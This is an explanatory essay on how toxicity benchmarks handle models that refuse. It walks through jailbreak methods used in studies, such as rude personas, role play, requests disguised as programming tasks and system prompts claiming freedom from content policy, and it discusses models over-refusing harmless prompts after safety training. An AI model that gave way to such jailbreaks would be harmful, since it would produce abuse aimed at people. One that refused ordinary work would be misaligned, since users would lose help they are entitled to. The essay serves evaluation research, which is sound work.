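# Measuring toxicity in language models that refuse: what jailbroken outputs reveal

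## What toxicity scores measure and how refusals lower them

A language model writes text one small piece, or token, at a time, drawing each from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, much of it from the web and some of it abusive. Researchers therefore test how readily the models write abusive language. They usually call this toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

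The tests date from a time when models continued whatever text they received. Most people now use language models as chat assistants, which usually decline requests for insults. A toxicity test then scores a polite apology and returns a number close to zero. That number is accurate for the apology but gives little information about what the model would have written if it had complied.

### How a toxicity test works

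The tester prompts the model, samples one or more responses, and passes each to a classifier, a second program that returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Many studies use Perspective API, the commercial service whose definition of toxicity is given above. Others use another language model as the classifier. *TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses Anthropic's Claude Haiku.

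Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) set the pattern for later work in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They used Perspective API to score sentences from a large corpus of English web pages. Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, so they drew 25,000 from each of four equal bands of the scale, 100,000 in all. They then cut each sentence in two and used the first half, about twelve tokens long on average, as the prompt. Perspective scored about 22,000 of these prompts as toxic and about 77,000 as non-toxic. Its developers calibrate the scores, so Gehman and colleagues read them as probabilities. A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that a reader would find the text toxic, not that the text is 70% as offensive as possible.

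Each model then continued every prompt 25 times, for up to 20 tokens. Two measures summarize the toxicity scores. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. On the non-toxic prompts, GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 0.50. On the toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.87 respectively.

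Both are worst-case measures, so they rise with the number of responses per prompt. In its *RealToxicityPrompts* entry, Stanford AIMS therefore warns against comparing the original figures with those from HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite that drew only five responses per prompt.

All five models in the 2020 study were base models, which have learned only to predict text, so they can continue half a sentence as it stands. A chat model has learned to reply to messages, and half a sentence is an odd message. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cannot or Should Not?* that the dataset contains no exchanges between a user and an assistant. Testers therefore have to put the fragment inside a request for a chat model, and their results also depend on how they word that request.

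In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested their assistants for bias by asking them to help finish a sentence. On a related test of gender bias, their trained models were less than a tenth as likely as plain ones to give any of the completions the test counted, and the researchers judged that noise would dominate the result.

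The design fails when a model refuses, because the 25 samples are then refusals instead of continuations, and the expected maximum toxicity is the score of the refusal rated most toxic. Sampling more often does not help much if the refusals are alike. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, collected 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o and found 72% of them identical. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons, but their refusals still do not continue the prompt.

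### How training lowers the score

Toxicity scores had begun to fall before refusal training became standard. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) took 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and used an open-source classifier to score the responses of base models of increasing size. Without any intervention, average toxicity rose steadily with model size on both sets. They then put fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each prompt. Toxicity dropped, and on the toxic prompts it dropped more for larger models. The assistant never refused a harmful request in these conversations, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, so some of the improvement may still have come from refusals. An average score does not distinguish milder writing from declining to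 write.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards responses that people prefer, and it can make refusal the normal reply to a toxic request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, sets out the standard procedure. People write good responses to a range of prompts, and the developers train a base model to imitate them. People then rank several responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a number, *r*, that reproduces the rankings. For a preferred response *w* and a rejected response *l*, training minimises

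−log σ(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The gap between two responses' rewards is the log odds that a person would prefer one to the other. If a refusal's reward is 2 points higher than an abusive answer's, the implied chance that a person prefers the refusal is about 88%. Finally, the developers train the language model to give responses with high rewards, but penalize it for drifting away from the model that imitated people. A constant β sets the weight of this penalty. At the exact optimum, this training multiplies the odds of one response against another by e^(reward gap/β), so a modest gap can turn a rare refusal into the usual reply.

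Whether refusals score higher depends on the people who judge them. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke their models into harmful or toxic responses and mark the worse of two at every turn. They observed that a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score on such prompts. The model only has to learn to recognise a harmful request, which is easier than learning to be helpful, and many of their early models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) later traced this habit to crowdworkers rewarding evasiveness.

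RLHF does not always lower toxicity, because its effect depends on the preferences used in training. OpenAI's labellers prioritised helpfulness when they produced the training data for InstructGPT, and the resulting model was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful language. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) likewise found no significant change in expected maximum toxicity from one training stage to the next. By contrast, *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a model with extensive safety training, reports a large drop. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups, 24.60% of the 70-billion-parameter base model's outputs were toxic, compared with 0.01% for the chat version. Training that rewards safe responses to harmful requests can lower the score a great deal, and refusing is the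 easiest such response to learn.

Even then, a model may refuse only some harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful queries. A model may also refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on another. Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, sampled 100 responses from Llama 2 to each of 200 prompts and counted those that opened with typical words of refusal. The share was high for most toxic prompts and low for most benign ones, with exceptions in both groups. In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, some of this variation arises in the reasoning. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that holding the reasoning fixed made the outcome much more consistent.

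### The arithmetic of an overall score

Suppose that every response is either a refusal, which declines the request, or a compliant answer. Overall toxicity is the mean toxicity score over all responses, refusals included. Conditional toxicity is the mean over the compliant answers alone. The two are related by

overall toxicity = refusal rate × mean score of refusals + compliance rate × conditional toxicity.

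At high refusal rates, a model's overall toxicity score depends mostly on how the classifier scores its refusals. Suppose a model refuses 98% of a set of prompts. Its refusals average 0.05 and its compliant answers average 0.70, a level most readers would find offensive. Its overall toxicity is 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.063. If the compliant answers became almost harmless, averaging 0.10, the overall score would fall only to 0.051. Scoring the refusals at 0.06 instead of 0.05 would change the original score by nearly as much, raising it to about 0.073.

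Very different models can have the same toxicity score. A model that refuses 90% of the prompts and answers the rest with a conditional toxicity of 0.18 also scores 0.063. It complies five times as often as the first model, but its answers are far less toxic. A developer can also lower the overall score by making the model refuse more often, without changing how it writes when it complies. Some of the extra refusals may be of legitimate requests. Meta's researchers saw such false refusals increase as they added safety data to Llama 2. False refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on prompts that only looked dangerous.

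A mean toxicity score is hard to interpret when it is unclear whether refusals are included. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for mental-health uses, reports that GPT-5.1 has an overall refusal rate of 98.7% under jailbreaks and a mean toxicity score of 0.978. If both numbers described the same responses, compliant answers could add at most 0.013 to the mean, even if each scored the maximum of 1. So either the refusals themselves scored as extremely toxic or the mean covers a different set of responses.

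Dividing responses into refusals and compliant answers is a simplification, and recent training methods make it less accurate. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method, used for OpenAI's GPT-5, that rewards the model for helping as far as it safely can. The model then often gives a partial answer or redirects the user to something harmless. Von Recum and colleagues would count a response that only partly carries out an instruction as a refusal, while another study might count it as compliance, and each choice gives a different conditional toxicity. The calculation can easily include a third class of response with its own rate and mean score, but classifying responses the same way in every study is harder.

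### Deployed behaviour, conditional toxicity and bare capability

People who ask how toxic a model is may want to know any of three things. The first is how often the model is toxic in use, with its refusals in place. Overall toxicity measures this if the prompts resemble what users send, and it may be all that matters to someone choosing a model for customer service. The second is how toxic the model is when it complies, which is conditional toxicity. The third is whether it can write toxic text at all.

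Any fluent model can almost certainly produce toxic text. Toxic writing needs no rare knowledge, unlike instructions for making a weapon, and a model that can finish a quotation or write dialogue for an unpleasant character has the vocabulary and grammar for an insult. Gehman and colleagues sampled from five base models without a prompt, and the expected maximum toxicity for each passed 0.5 within 100 attempts. Preference training alone does not remove this ability. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues started from an assistant trained with RLHF only for helpfulness and described its first responses to harmful prompts as typically "quite harmful and toxic". Showing that a model has a "latent toxic capability" in this sense is therefore of very little use, because nearly every model has one and its presence cannot be used to rank them.

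A more useful notion is latent toxicity, the toxicity a model would show on a given set of prompts if it did not refuse them. The amount can differ between models. Researchers always have to infer it from other answers, because they cannot observe the answers a model did not give.

Conditional toxicity can be a misleading stand-in for latent toxicity because models do not refuse at random. For example, if 50 of 100 prompts would draw answers scoring 0.2 and the other 50 would draw answers scoring 0.8, latent toxicity is 0.5. But if the model refuses all of the second group and answers some of the first, its conditional toxicity is 0.2, because the refusals exclude all the higher-scoring answers from the average.

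A model trained with RLHF will usually refuse a plain request for toxic text, which leaves a tester almost nothing to score except refusals. Testers can obtain some of the missing answers with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, typically by changing the request's form or setting. The toxicity scores of these answers can serve as evidence of the toxicity that refusals kept out of the model's ordinary responses. The benchmark TrustLLM uses jailbreaks to measure toxicity for this reason.

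Toxicity scores for jailbroken outputs do at least measure something that a count of successful jailbreaks doesn't. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) steered models towards particular moods and ran TrustLLM's tests on them. The "joyful" models were much easier to jailbreak than the neutral or "angry" ones, but they were less likely to produce toxic language even when a jailbreak succeeded.

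## ChatGPT: near-zero benchmark toxicity and toxic assigned personas

Within two months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers had shown that it could score close to zero on a toxicity benchmark and still write abuse when prompted in certain ways. *Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking* (Zhuo, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested the 15 December version on a random 80% of RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective API scored one output in 200, a toxic fraction of 0.005, above the threshold for toxic text. This fraction is a share of all outputs, so it is not comparable with the toxicity probabilities of Gehman and colleagues.

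Zhuo and colleagues compared ChatGPT with a medium-sized model from Cohere, which had a toxic fraction of 0.007, and with Google's 11-billion-parameter T5, which had 0.009. The researchers gave those two models five worked examples before each prompt but gave ChatGPT none, because its users do not usually supply any.

The same researchers then tried to make ChatGPT toxic. It refused a plain request to say something toxic. They next took a list of especially rude fictional characters from an online psychometrics project and told ChatGPT to answer as each of them. Of the 43 answers, 42 were toxic (0.977).

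Comparing the two fractions doesn't isolate the persona's effect, because the request changed too. The benchmark prompts ChatGPT to complete a sentence, while the case study asked outright for toxic text. A fair baseline for the 42 answers would be how often ChatGPT met the same request without a persona, but the paper's only evidence of that is one printed refusal.

### Cleaner data or refusals?

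Zhuo and colleagues first suggested that ChatGPT's low benchmark score "may be due to" a cleaner training dataset, but in their summary they gave the cleaner dataset as the cause. They did not test this. In their own results, ChatGPT gave 42 toxic answers out of 43, so it must have seen enough abuse to imitate it. Cleaner data might still make toxic continuations rarer without removing the ability to write them.

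Another of their experiments shows how much ChatGPT was refusing. They wrote 100 requests for help with unsafe, unethical or illegal acts, and ChatGPT answered two. When they recast the other 98 as role play or creative writing, it answered 95. The training data was the same both times, so the difference cannot come from it. But these requests concerned acts such as theft and drug offenses, and a model may treat insults differently.

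Refusals may not explain the benchmark score either. T5 had no chat training that would teach it to refuse, yet its toxic fraction was also below 1%. The five examples may have steered it towards harmless text, a possibility that Zhuo and colleagues raise about the comparison models in their bias tests. ChatGPT's toxic fraction combines refusals with continuations, and the paper doesn't report the number of refusals, so we can't tell how much they lowered it.

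Better evidence comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in much the same way as ChatGPT but did not train to refuse. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports mean toxicity scores for one completion of each of 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, spread evenly over the range of prompt toxicity. With no further instruction, GPT-3 scored 0.231 and InstructGPT scored 0.234. When instructed to be polite and respectful, GPT-3 scored 0.233 and InstructGPT scored 0.196. When instructed to be as biased and offensive as possible, GPT-3 scored 0.285 and InstructGPT scored 0.400.

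An intermediate model, which had only learned to imitate responses written by people, reached 0.256 under the offensive instruction. So most of InstructGPT's extra toxicity on request came with the later stage, reinforcement learning. That stage made the model better at following instructions, including the instruction to be offensive, but probably did not teach it new insults. OpenAI had left refusals for later work and chosen to let the model comply with harmful requests, partly because toxic text has legitimate uses, such as supplementing training data.

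Human feedback alone did not make InstructGPT less toxic, either by default or under the offensive instruction, so refusal training is more likely why ChatGPT refused a plain request for toxic text. The same result complicates any persona test, because a model that convincingly imitates a rude character is also following an instruction.

### Ninety assigned personas

In *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues ran the persona test on a much larger scale. In March 2023 they collected just over half a million responses from gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered to software developers. They set the persona in the system prompt, an instruction that a developer can apply to a whole conversation. Of their 90 personas, 69 were historical figures, 12 were ordinary names from six countries, and nine were bare descriptions such as "a good person" or "a bad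 person".

The model did two tasks under each persona. In the first, it had to say something, usually something bad, about each of more than 120 subjects, including countries, religions, professions and genders. The researchers sampled five responses per subject and kept the highest toxicity score. In the second, the model wrote one continuation for each of 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, drawn equally from ten bands of toxicity.

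They also measured how often the model answered requests that invited toxic text. They called this the probability of responding, which is in effect a compliance rate. They found refusals by searching for stock openings such as apologies and for the words "language model", and they checked the method by hand on 200 responses.

| Persona | Probability of responding | Toxicity, remarks on subjects | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts |
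|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| A nasty person | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Dictators, average | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Businesspeople, average | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The most toxic personas raised the score for remarks almost sixfold, but they also nearly eliminated refusals, and it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from that. Deshpande and colleagues write that they measured toxicity when the model did respond, which suggests conditional toxicity, but they kept the highest of five scores. If the probabilities in the table held for these requests, the model answered an average of 0.65 times in five attempts without a persona and 4.8 times as "a bad person". The highest of nearly five scores will usually exceed a single score, even if the answers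 are equally toxic on average. If the attempts were independent, the model without a persona would have refused all five times for about half of the subjects (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50), and Deshpande and colleagues don't explain how they handled such cases in the average.

The continuation task used one response per prompt, so its scores do not depend on taking a maximum over several responses. The score still rose from 0.09 to 0.42 for the persona "a bad person", so the persona effect was not just a product of the scoring. Historical figures had much less effect on this task. Dictator personas averaged 0.40 when asked for remarks but only 0.16 when continuing sentences, so a benchmark of sentence fragments would have missed most of their effect.

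The wording of the request also mattered. When the researchers asked for something "toxic" about a subject, the model answered 55% of the time, with a toxicity of 0.32. When they asked it simply to say something about the subject, it always answered, with a lower toxicity of 0.17, though more than 8% of the responses still scored above 0.5. Explicitly asking for toxic text is therefore a poor way to find the toxicity that users might encounter without asking for it.

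Deshpande and colleagues argue that the results show discriminatory biases inherent in the model and the brittleness of RLHF, which in their view relies on people to apply "toxicity patches". Much of the same data also fits the role-playing explanation. When they asked an older OpenAI model for the probability that each persona was "bad", the answers correlated with the persona's toxicity at 0.7, as one would expect if ChatGPT wrote the way it supposed such a person would speak. If so, a high toxicity score for a dictator mostly reflects how ChatGPT portrays dictators, and is weak evidence of how it writes without an assigned persona.

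Role play does not as easily explain which groups the model targeted. Averaged over all personas, remarks about Northern Europeans scored 0.29 and remarks about Africans 0.10, and men received more toxicity than women. Deshpande and colleagues note that this reverses the usual pattern of online abuse, and they suspect bias in the human feedback used for RLHF. If they are right, safety training still shaped the model's answers after the persona had overcome most of its refusals, so the answers do not show what the model would have written without that training. Their comparison also mixes many personas and tasks, whereas DecodingTrust, a later benchmark, tested the same text prompts with two system prompts.

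### Later versions and expired jailbreaks

Zhang, Shen and colleagues later scored GPT-4's responses to 52,002 ordinary instructions, from factual questions to requests for poems, in *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023). The mean toxicity score was 0.027, and only 13 responses scored above 0.5. Some of those 13 answered innocent questions about language, such as a request for a substitute for a rude word. A model can therefore have a low average score without refusing often if the prompts rarely call for toxic language.

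GPT-4 also wrote insults on request, without a jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues gave it 20 prompts, each asking for an insult in a particular literary style. It answered all of them, with a mean toxicity of 0.478, but refused when they asked for insults aimed at an identifiable group. GPT-3.5 answered 86% of the time, with a mean of 0.334.

GPT-3.5's refusals can account for at most about 40% of the gap between the two models, although the paper gives them as the main reason for it. Even if every refusal scored zero, GPT-3.5's other answers would average 0.334 / 0.86 ≈ 0.39, still well below GPT-4's average. The rest of the gap must come from milder insults.

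Personas made much less difference in this study. Zhang and colleagues assigned GPT-4 five foul-mouthed characters from film and television, and the mean score rose from 0.543 to 0.581 on the insult prompts and from 0.104 to 0.126 on ten random prompts. OpenAI may have made its newer model more resistant to personas, but the smaller effect could also have other causes. Zhang and colleagues told the model only who it was, while Deshpande and colleagues told it to copy the persona's style and vocabulary. The insult prompts also produced toxic answers without a persona, which left less room for an increase.

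GPT-4's scores also vary by chance. Without a role, its mean score on the 20 insult prompts in English was 0.406, 0.478 or 0.543, depending on the experiment in the paper. This spread is more than three times the 0.038 increase that the characters produced. Twenty prompts are too few to detect an increase that small when the model's answers vary from run to run.

Jailbreaks can also stop working. Zhang and colleagues tried a method published earlier in 2023 that disguised a harmful request as part of a programming task. The model pieced the request together, identified it as hateful and refused. They believed that OpenAI had fixed the weakness in an update. They add that most such prompts stop working over time, which is plausible, but they show only one failed attempt and give no failure rate.

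Newer jailbreaks found online did work. With one of them, the model answered an innocuous question about financial advice with insults and profanity. The jailbreak included instructions to swear constantly and insult the user, so the toxicity came at least partly from those instructions. StrongREJECT, a later benchmark, uses harmless questions to examine how jailbreaks alter a model's answers.

These changes make a toxicity score based on jailbreaks hard to repeat. Suppose a jailbreak works on 90% of attempts, the compliant answers average 0.70 and the refusals average 0.05. Overall toxicity is 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.635. The developer then trains the model to recognise this jailbreak, and it now works on only 2% of attempts. Overall toxicity falls to 0.063, although the compliant answers still average 0.70. Someone who saw only the two overall scores might conclude that the model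 had become ten times less toxic.

If a tester replaces a blocked jailbreak with one that still works, the new scores cannot be compared with the old ones, because the instructions have changed along with the model. For example, if the old jailbreak merely disguised the request and the new one demands profanity, the score can rise even if the model has not changed. Keeping the old jailbreak mostly measures whether the developer has blocked it. Publishing a jailbreak may get it blocked sooner, since Zhang and colleagues judged jailbreaks of this kind easy to identify and patch.

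The three ChatGPT studies differ in how precisely they identified the model they tested. Zhuo and colleagues warned that ChatGPT may have gone through three versions in two months, each trained on new data, and that OpenAI had not disclosed its settings. Deshpande and colleagues gave the model's general name and the month. Zhang and colleagues named dated snapshots, which are versions that a developer keeps unchanged under a fixed label, so others could send the same prompts to the same model for as long as OpenAI offered it. A later tester who has the snapshot, the exact jailbreak and the sampling settings can at least rerun the measurement. The tester also needs separate figures for the refusal rate and the conditional toxicity to compare the results with those of a newer model.

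## DecodingTrust: the same text prompts under two system prompts

Testers can isolate the effect of a jailbreak by keeping the model and the text prompts fixed and changing only the instructions around them. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with March 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model continued the same sentence fragments from RealToxicityPrompts under two system prompts. The benign prompt described the model only as a helpful assistant, while the adversarial one encouraged it to be rude.

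Wang and colleagues used about 1,200 toxic and 1,200 non-toxic fragments. The toxic fragments were the ones the dataset flags as "challenging" because they most reliably draw toxic text from language models. The non-toxic ones were a random sample. For comparison, they also tested three sizes of GPT-3, none trained with RLHF or to follow instructions.

The adversarial condition changed both the system prompt and the user message. The system prompt told the model that it was not bound by OpenAI's content policy and expressed a preference for toxic language, and the user message repeated this before giving the fragment. The experiment therefore measures the effect of both messages together. A company that deploys a chatbot normally writes the system prompt, so it can't infer from these results how much toxic text a hostile user could elicit through user messages alone.

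Both measures come from the original RealToxicityPrompts study. Suppose that a tester gives a model *m* prompts and samples *n* responses to each. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the toxicity score of response *j* to prompt *i*, the highest score for that prompt is

*M*ᵢ = max(*s*ᵢ₁, *s*ᵢ₂, …, *s*ᵢₙ).

The two measures are then

expected maximum toxicity = (*M*₁ + *M*₂ + … + *M*ₘ) / *m*

toxicity probability = (number of prompts with *M*ᵢ ≥ 0.5) / *m*.

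Wang and colleagues sampled 25 responses per prompt and scored them with Perspective API.

| System prompt | Model | Toxic prompts: expected maximum toxicity | Toxic prompts: toxicity probability | Non-toxic prompts: expected maximum toxicity | Non-toxic prompts: toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3 (Ada, smallest) | 0.85 | 100% | 0.43 | 30% |
| None | GPT-3 (Curie) | 0.85 | 100% | 0.41 | 26% |
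| None | GPT-3 (Davinci, largest) | 0.84 | 100% | 0.43 | 31% |
| Benign | GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 32% | 0.13 | 1.2% |
| Benign | GPT-4 | 0.38 | 31% | 0.11 | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 98% | 0.76 | 99% |
| Adversarial | GPT-4 | 0.94 | 100% | 0.91 | 100% |

With the benign prompt, both chat models were far less toxic than GPT-3. GPT-4's toxicity probability on the non-toxic fragments was 0.3%, or about four fragments out of 1,200. But each chat model still produced at least one toxic continuation for nearly a third of the toxic fragments.

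The adversarial prompt raised GPT-4's expected maximum toxicity by 0.56 on the toxic fragments and by 0.80 on the non-toxic ones. For GPT-3.5, the increases were 0.49 and 0.63. The two models scored almost the same under the benign prompt, but GPT-4 was clearly more toxic under the adversarial one. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 follows instructions more accurately, including harmful ones.

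### What repeated sampling does to the scores

Worst-case measures can turn rare events into high scores. If each response to a prompt has an independent probability *p* of being toxic, the probability of at least one toxic response among *n* is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each response has a 1% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic response is about 5% for five responses and 22% for 25. If each has a 20% chance, it is 99.6% for 25. So a toxicity probability of 100% is, on its own, compatible with only about one response in five being toxic.

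A 25-sample score can't be converted into a 5-sample score without knowing how the risk is spread over the prompts. GPT-4's toxicity probability on the toxic fragments was 31% under the benign prompt. If every fragment carried the same risk, each response had about a 1.5% chance of being toxic, and five samples would have given about 7%. But if GPT-4 always gave toxic responses to 31% of the fragments and never to the rest, five samples would also have given 31%.

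Expected maximum toxicity has the same problem. Suppose a model's responses score 0.1 nine times in ten and 0.8 otherwise. The mean score is 0.17 however many responses the tester samples, but the expected maximum toxicity rises from 0.39 with five responses to 0.75 with 25.

Using the same number of samples does not guarantee comparable scores either. Gehman and colleagues also took 25 samples per prompt from GPT-3, and their expected maximum toxicity for non-toxic prompts was 0.52, compared with 0.43 in DecodingTrust. They limited continuations to 20 tokens, while DecodingTrust allowed up to 150. The studies also used different samples of prompts and ran Perspective API about three years apart.

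Taking the maximum also makes a score less sensitive to refusals. More refusals usually lower a mean score, but a single toxic answer can produce a high maximum. If a model had a 90% chance of refusing on each independent attempt, it would still answer 93% of prompts at least once in 25 attempts. Even at a 98% refusal rate, it would answer 40% of them at least once. Refusals lower these measures substantially only when the model refuses a prompt almost every time.

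### More toxic prompts, less toxic answers

Another experiment in DecodingTrust suggests that some prompts do get such consistent refusals. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 continue the toxic fragments. They then cut the resulting sentences in half and kept the most toxic halves as new prompts. The original fragments had an average toxicity score of 0.76, compared with 0.92 for the new prompts written by GPT-3.5 and 0.96 for those written by GPT-4.

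On the prompts GPT-4 wrote, the largest GPT-3 became more toxic. Its expected maximum toxicity rose from 0.84 to 0.90. Under the benign system prompt, GPT-4 itself appeared to become less toxic. Its expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.38 to 0.24 and its toxicity probability from 31% to 19%.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that the chat models refused more of the new prompts. They mention refusals of some toxic fragments but give no refusal rate, so readers cannot check this directly. The results under the adversarial system prompt support the conjecture. GPT-4's expected maximum toxicity there was 0.94 on the old prompts and 0.95 on the new ones, so it could evidently continue the new prompts just as abusively. The paper's general conclusion that more toxic prompts provoke more toxic text therefore fails for the two chat models under the benign system prompt.

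### The same test at each stage of training

GPT-3 differs from the two chat models in more than preference training, so DecodingTrust cannot show which stage of training lowered their scores. *More RLHF, More Trust?* followed four small models through each stage: three Pythia models and Llama-7B, ranging from 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. It used the same kinds of toxic and non-toxic fragments as DecodingTrust, with benign and adversarial system prompts much like DecodingTrust's.

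The training data consisted of about 100,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public preference dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, each model learned to imitate the preferred response in each pair. The researchers then trained one copy of each fine-tuned model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model, and another copy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a reward model.

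DPO relies on the relationship between rewards and odds in RLHF: at the exact optimum, the reward gap is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training changed the odds. Substituting this for *r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*) in the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

−log σ(β log[π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)] − β log[π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)]).

Here π is the model's current probability of giving a response, and π₀ is its probability before this stage. Training lowers the loss by increasing the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's.

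Expected maximum toxicity rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning and fell again after PPO or DPO, with a negligible net effect. The pattern was similar for all four combinations of fragments and system prompts.

The study attributes this to toxicity in the preference data. The preferred responses had an average Perspective API score of 0.13, with 5.7% above 0.5, while the rejected responses averaged 0.18, with 8.6% above 0.5. By this explanation, supervised fine-tuning taught the models to imitate some toxic responses, and PPO and DPO then pushed them away from the rejected responses, which were usually more toxic.

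The explanation for PPO and DPO is plausible, but the one for supervised fine-tuning is weaker. Imitating the preferred responses should make a model more toxic only if the model started out less toxic than those responses. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 averaged 0.231 on a broad range of RealToxicityPrompts, well above 0.13. Pythia and Llama may have started lower, but the small rise could also be noise.

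The models' outputs also became less varied. This can lower expected maximum toxicity even if the typical response is no milder, because the highest score in a set tends to lie closer to the average. The study measured variety with perplexity, which is lower when a model's text is more predictable. For Llama-7B, it fell from 6.38 before training to 5.72 after PPO and 5.94 after DPO.

These scores are not comparable with DecodingTrust's because the study sampled five responses per prompt instead of 25 and halved the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is.

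### Translated prompts

An adversarial system prompt does not always raise toxicity. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to translate the *XTRUST* test into ten languages other than English, and tested five models, including later versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than DecodingTrust used. No model's average toxicity rose under the adversarial prompt, and GPT-4's fell from 9.4 to 4.3 on a scale where lower is better.

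The averages hide differences between languages. The adversarial prompt raised the figure for all five models in Arabic but lowered it for all five in French and Spanish. The models may have refused more often in some languages, or the translated instruction may have been weaker. Some figures also look unreliable. GPT-3.5 scored exactly zero in Korean and Russian under both prompts, which could mean usable responses were missing.

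### Obedience or hidden toxicity?

The main objection to DecodingTrust's adversarial scores is that the system prompt asks for rude language. A model that follows the instruction will produce rude text regardless of what it would have written otherwise. A high score may therefore reflect instruction-following and provide little evidence of toxicity previously masked by refusals.

The comparison with GPT-3 supports this objection. If the adversarial prompt only removed refusals, GPT-3.5 should have written about as abusively as a similar model that does not refuse. On the toxic fragments, the results were close, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.86 for GPT-3.5 and 0.84 for the largest GPT-3. On the non-toxic fragments, however, GPT-3.5 scored 0.76 and GPT-4 scored 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the same GPT-3. GPT-3 is an imperfect stand-in for the base models behind the two chat models,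 but differences this large suggest that the adversarial prompt itself added toxicity.

Wang and colleagues also compared 33 system prompts on the toxic fragments, generating one continuation per fragment. Some gave direct instructions, while others used role play, recast the task or asked for the answer as a computer program. Direct instructions raised toxicity most on average, and the three most effective prompts all told the model to include swear words.

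The choice of system prompt also affected the comparison between models. Across four system prompts that Wang and colleagues examined more closely, GPT-4's average toxicity ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 and exceeded GPT-3.5's by 0.02 to 0.54. Depending on the prompt, a tester could therefore report that the two models were almost equally toxic or that GPT-4 was far more toxic.

The strongest evidence comes from a separate experiment on stereotypes, in which Wang and colleagues tested permission and instruction separately. They asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 statements that stereotyped various groups, and sampled 25 responses to each. One system prompt was neutral, a second told the model that offensive statements were acceptable, and a third told it to be biased against the group in question.

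Permission raised the average rate of agreement by only 0.008 for GPT-3.5 and 0.057 for GPT-4. The instruction to be biased raised it by a further 0.346 and 0.535. Permission might have had a larger effect if training had merely been holding back a strong bias. But permission may have been too weak to overcome the training, so the result does not rule out a hidden bias. Agreeing with a stereotype is also a different task from writing abuse.

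A defender of DecodingTrust can reply that following such an instruction is itself a risk in deployment. Wang and colleagues were concerned about attackers who tamper with a model's instructions. If a model follows whatever instructions it is given, anyone who controls them could use it to harass people, and the abuse would hurt the victims whether or not it reflected a hidden disposition. But some requests for toxic text have legitimate purposes, so following them is not always a failure.

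The reply is sound as a point about how toxic someone can make a model by asking for toxicity, which the adversarial score helps to show. To estimate the risk in practice, a deployer would also need to know who can give such an instruction and how often they are likely to. But the score is poor evidence of latent toxicity. A better test would remove the refusals without requesting rudeness, for example by only giving the model permission and checking that it then complied.

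### Measuring the gap between ordinary and attacked prompts

Another way to reduce the problem is to include the harmful request in both conditions, so that the jailbreak changes only how the tester presents it. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, does this in its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes the draft version.

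The benchmark starts with 1,200 prompts across twelve categories of hazard, one of which is hate. A judge, itself a language model, decides whether each response violates the benchmark's safety standard. The testers then rewrite every prompt with each of a set of jailbreaks, using methods such as role play and translation, and the same judge assesses the new responses. The main result is the resilience gap:

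resilience gap = share of acceptable responses without attacks − share with attacks.

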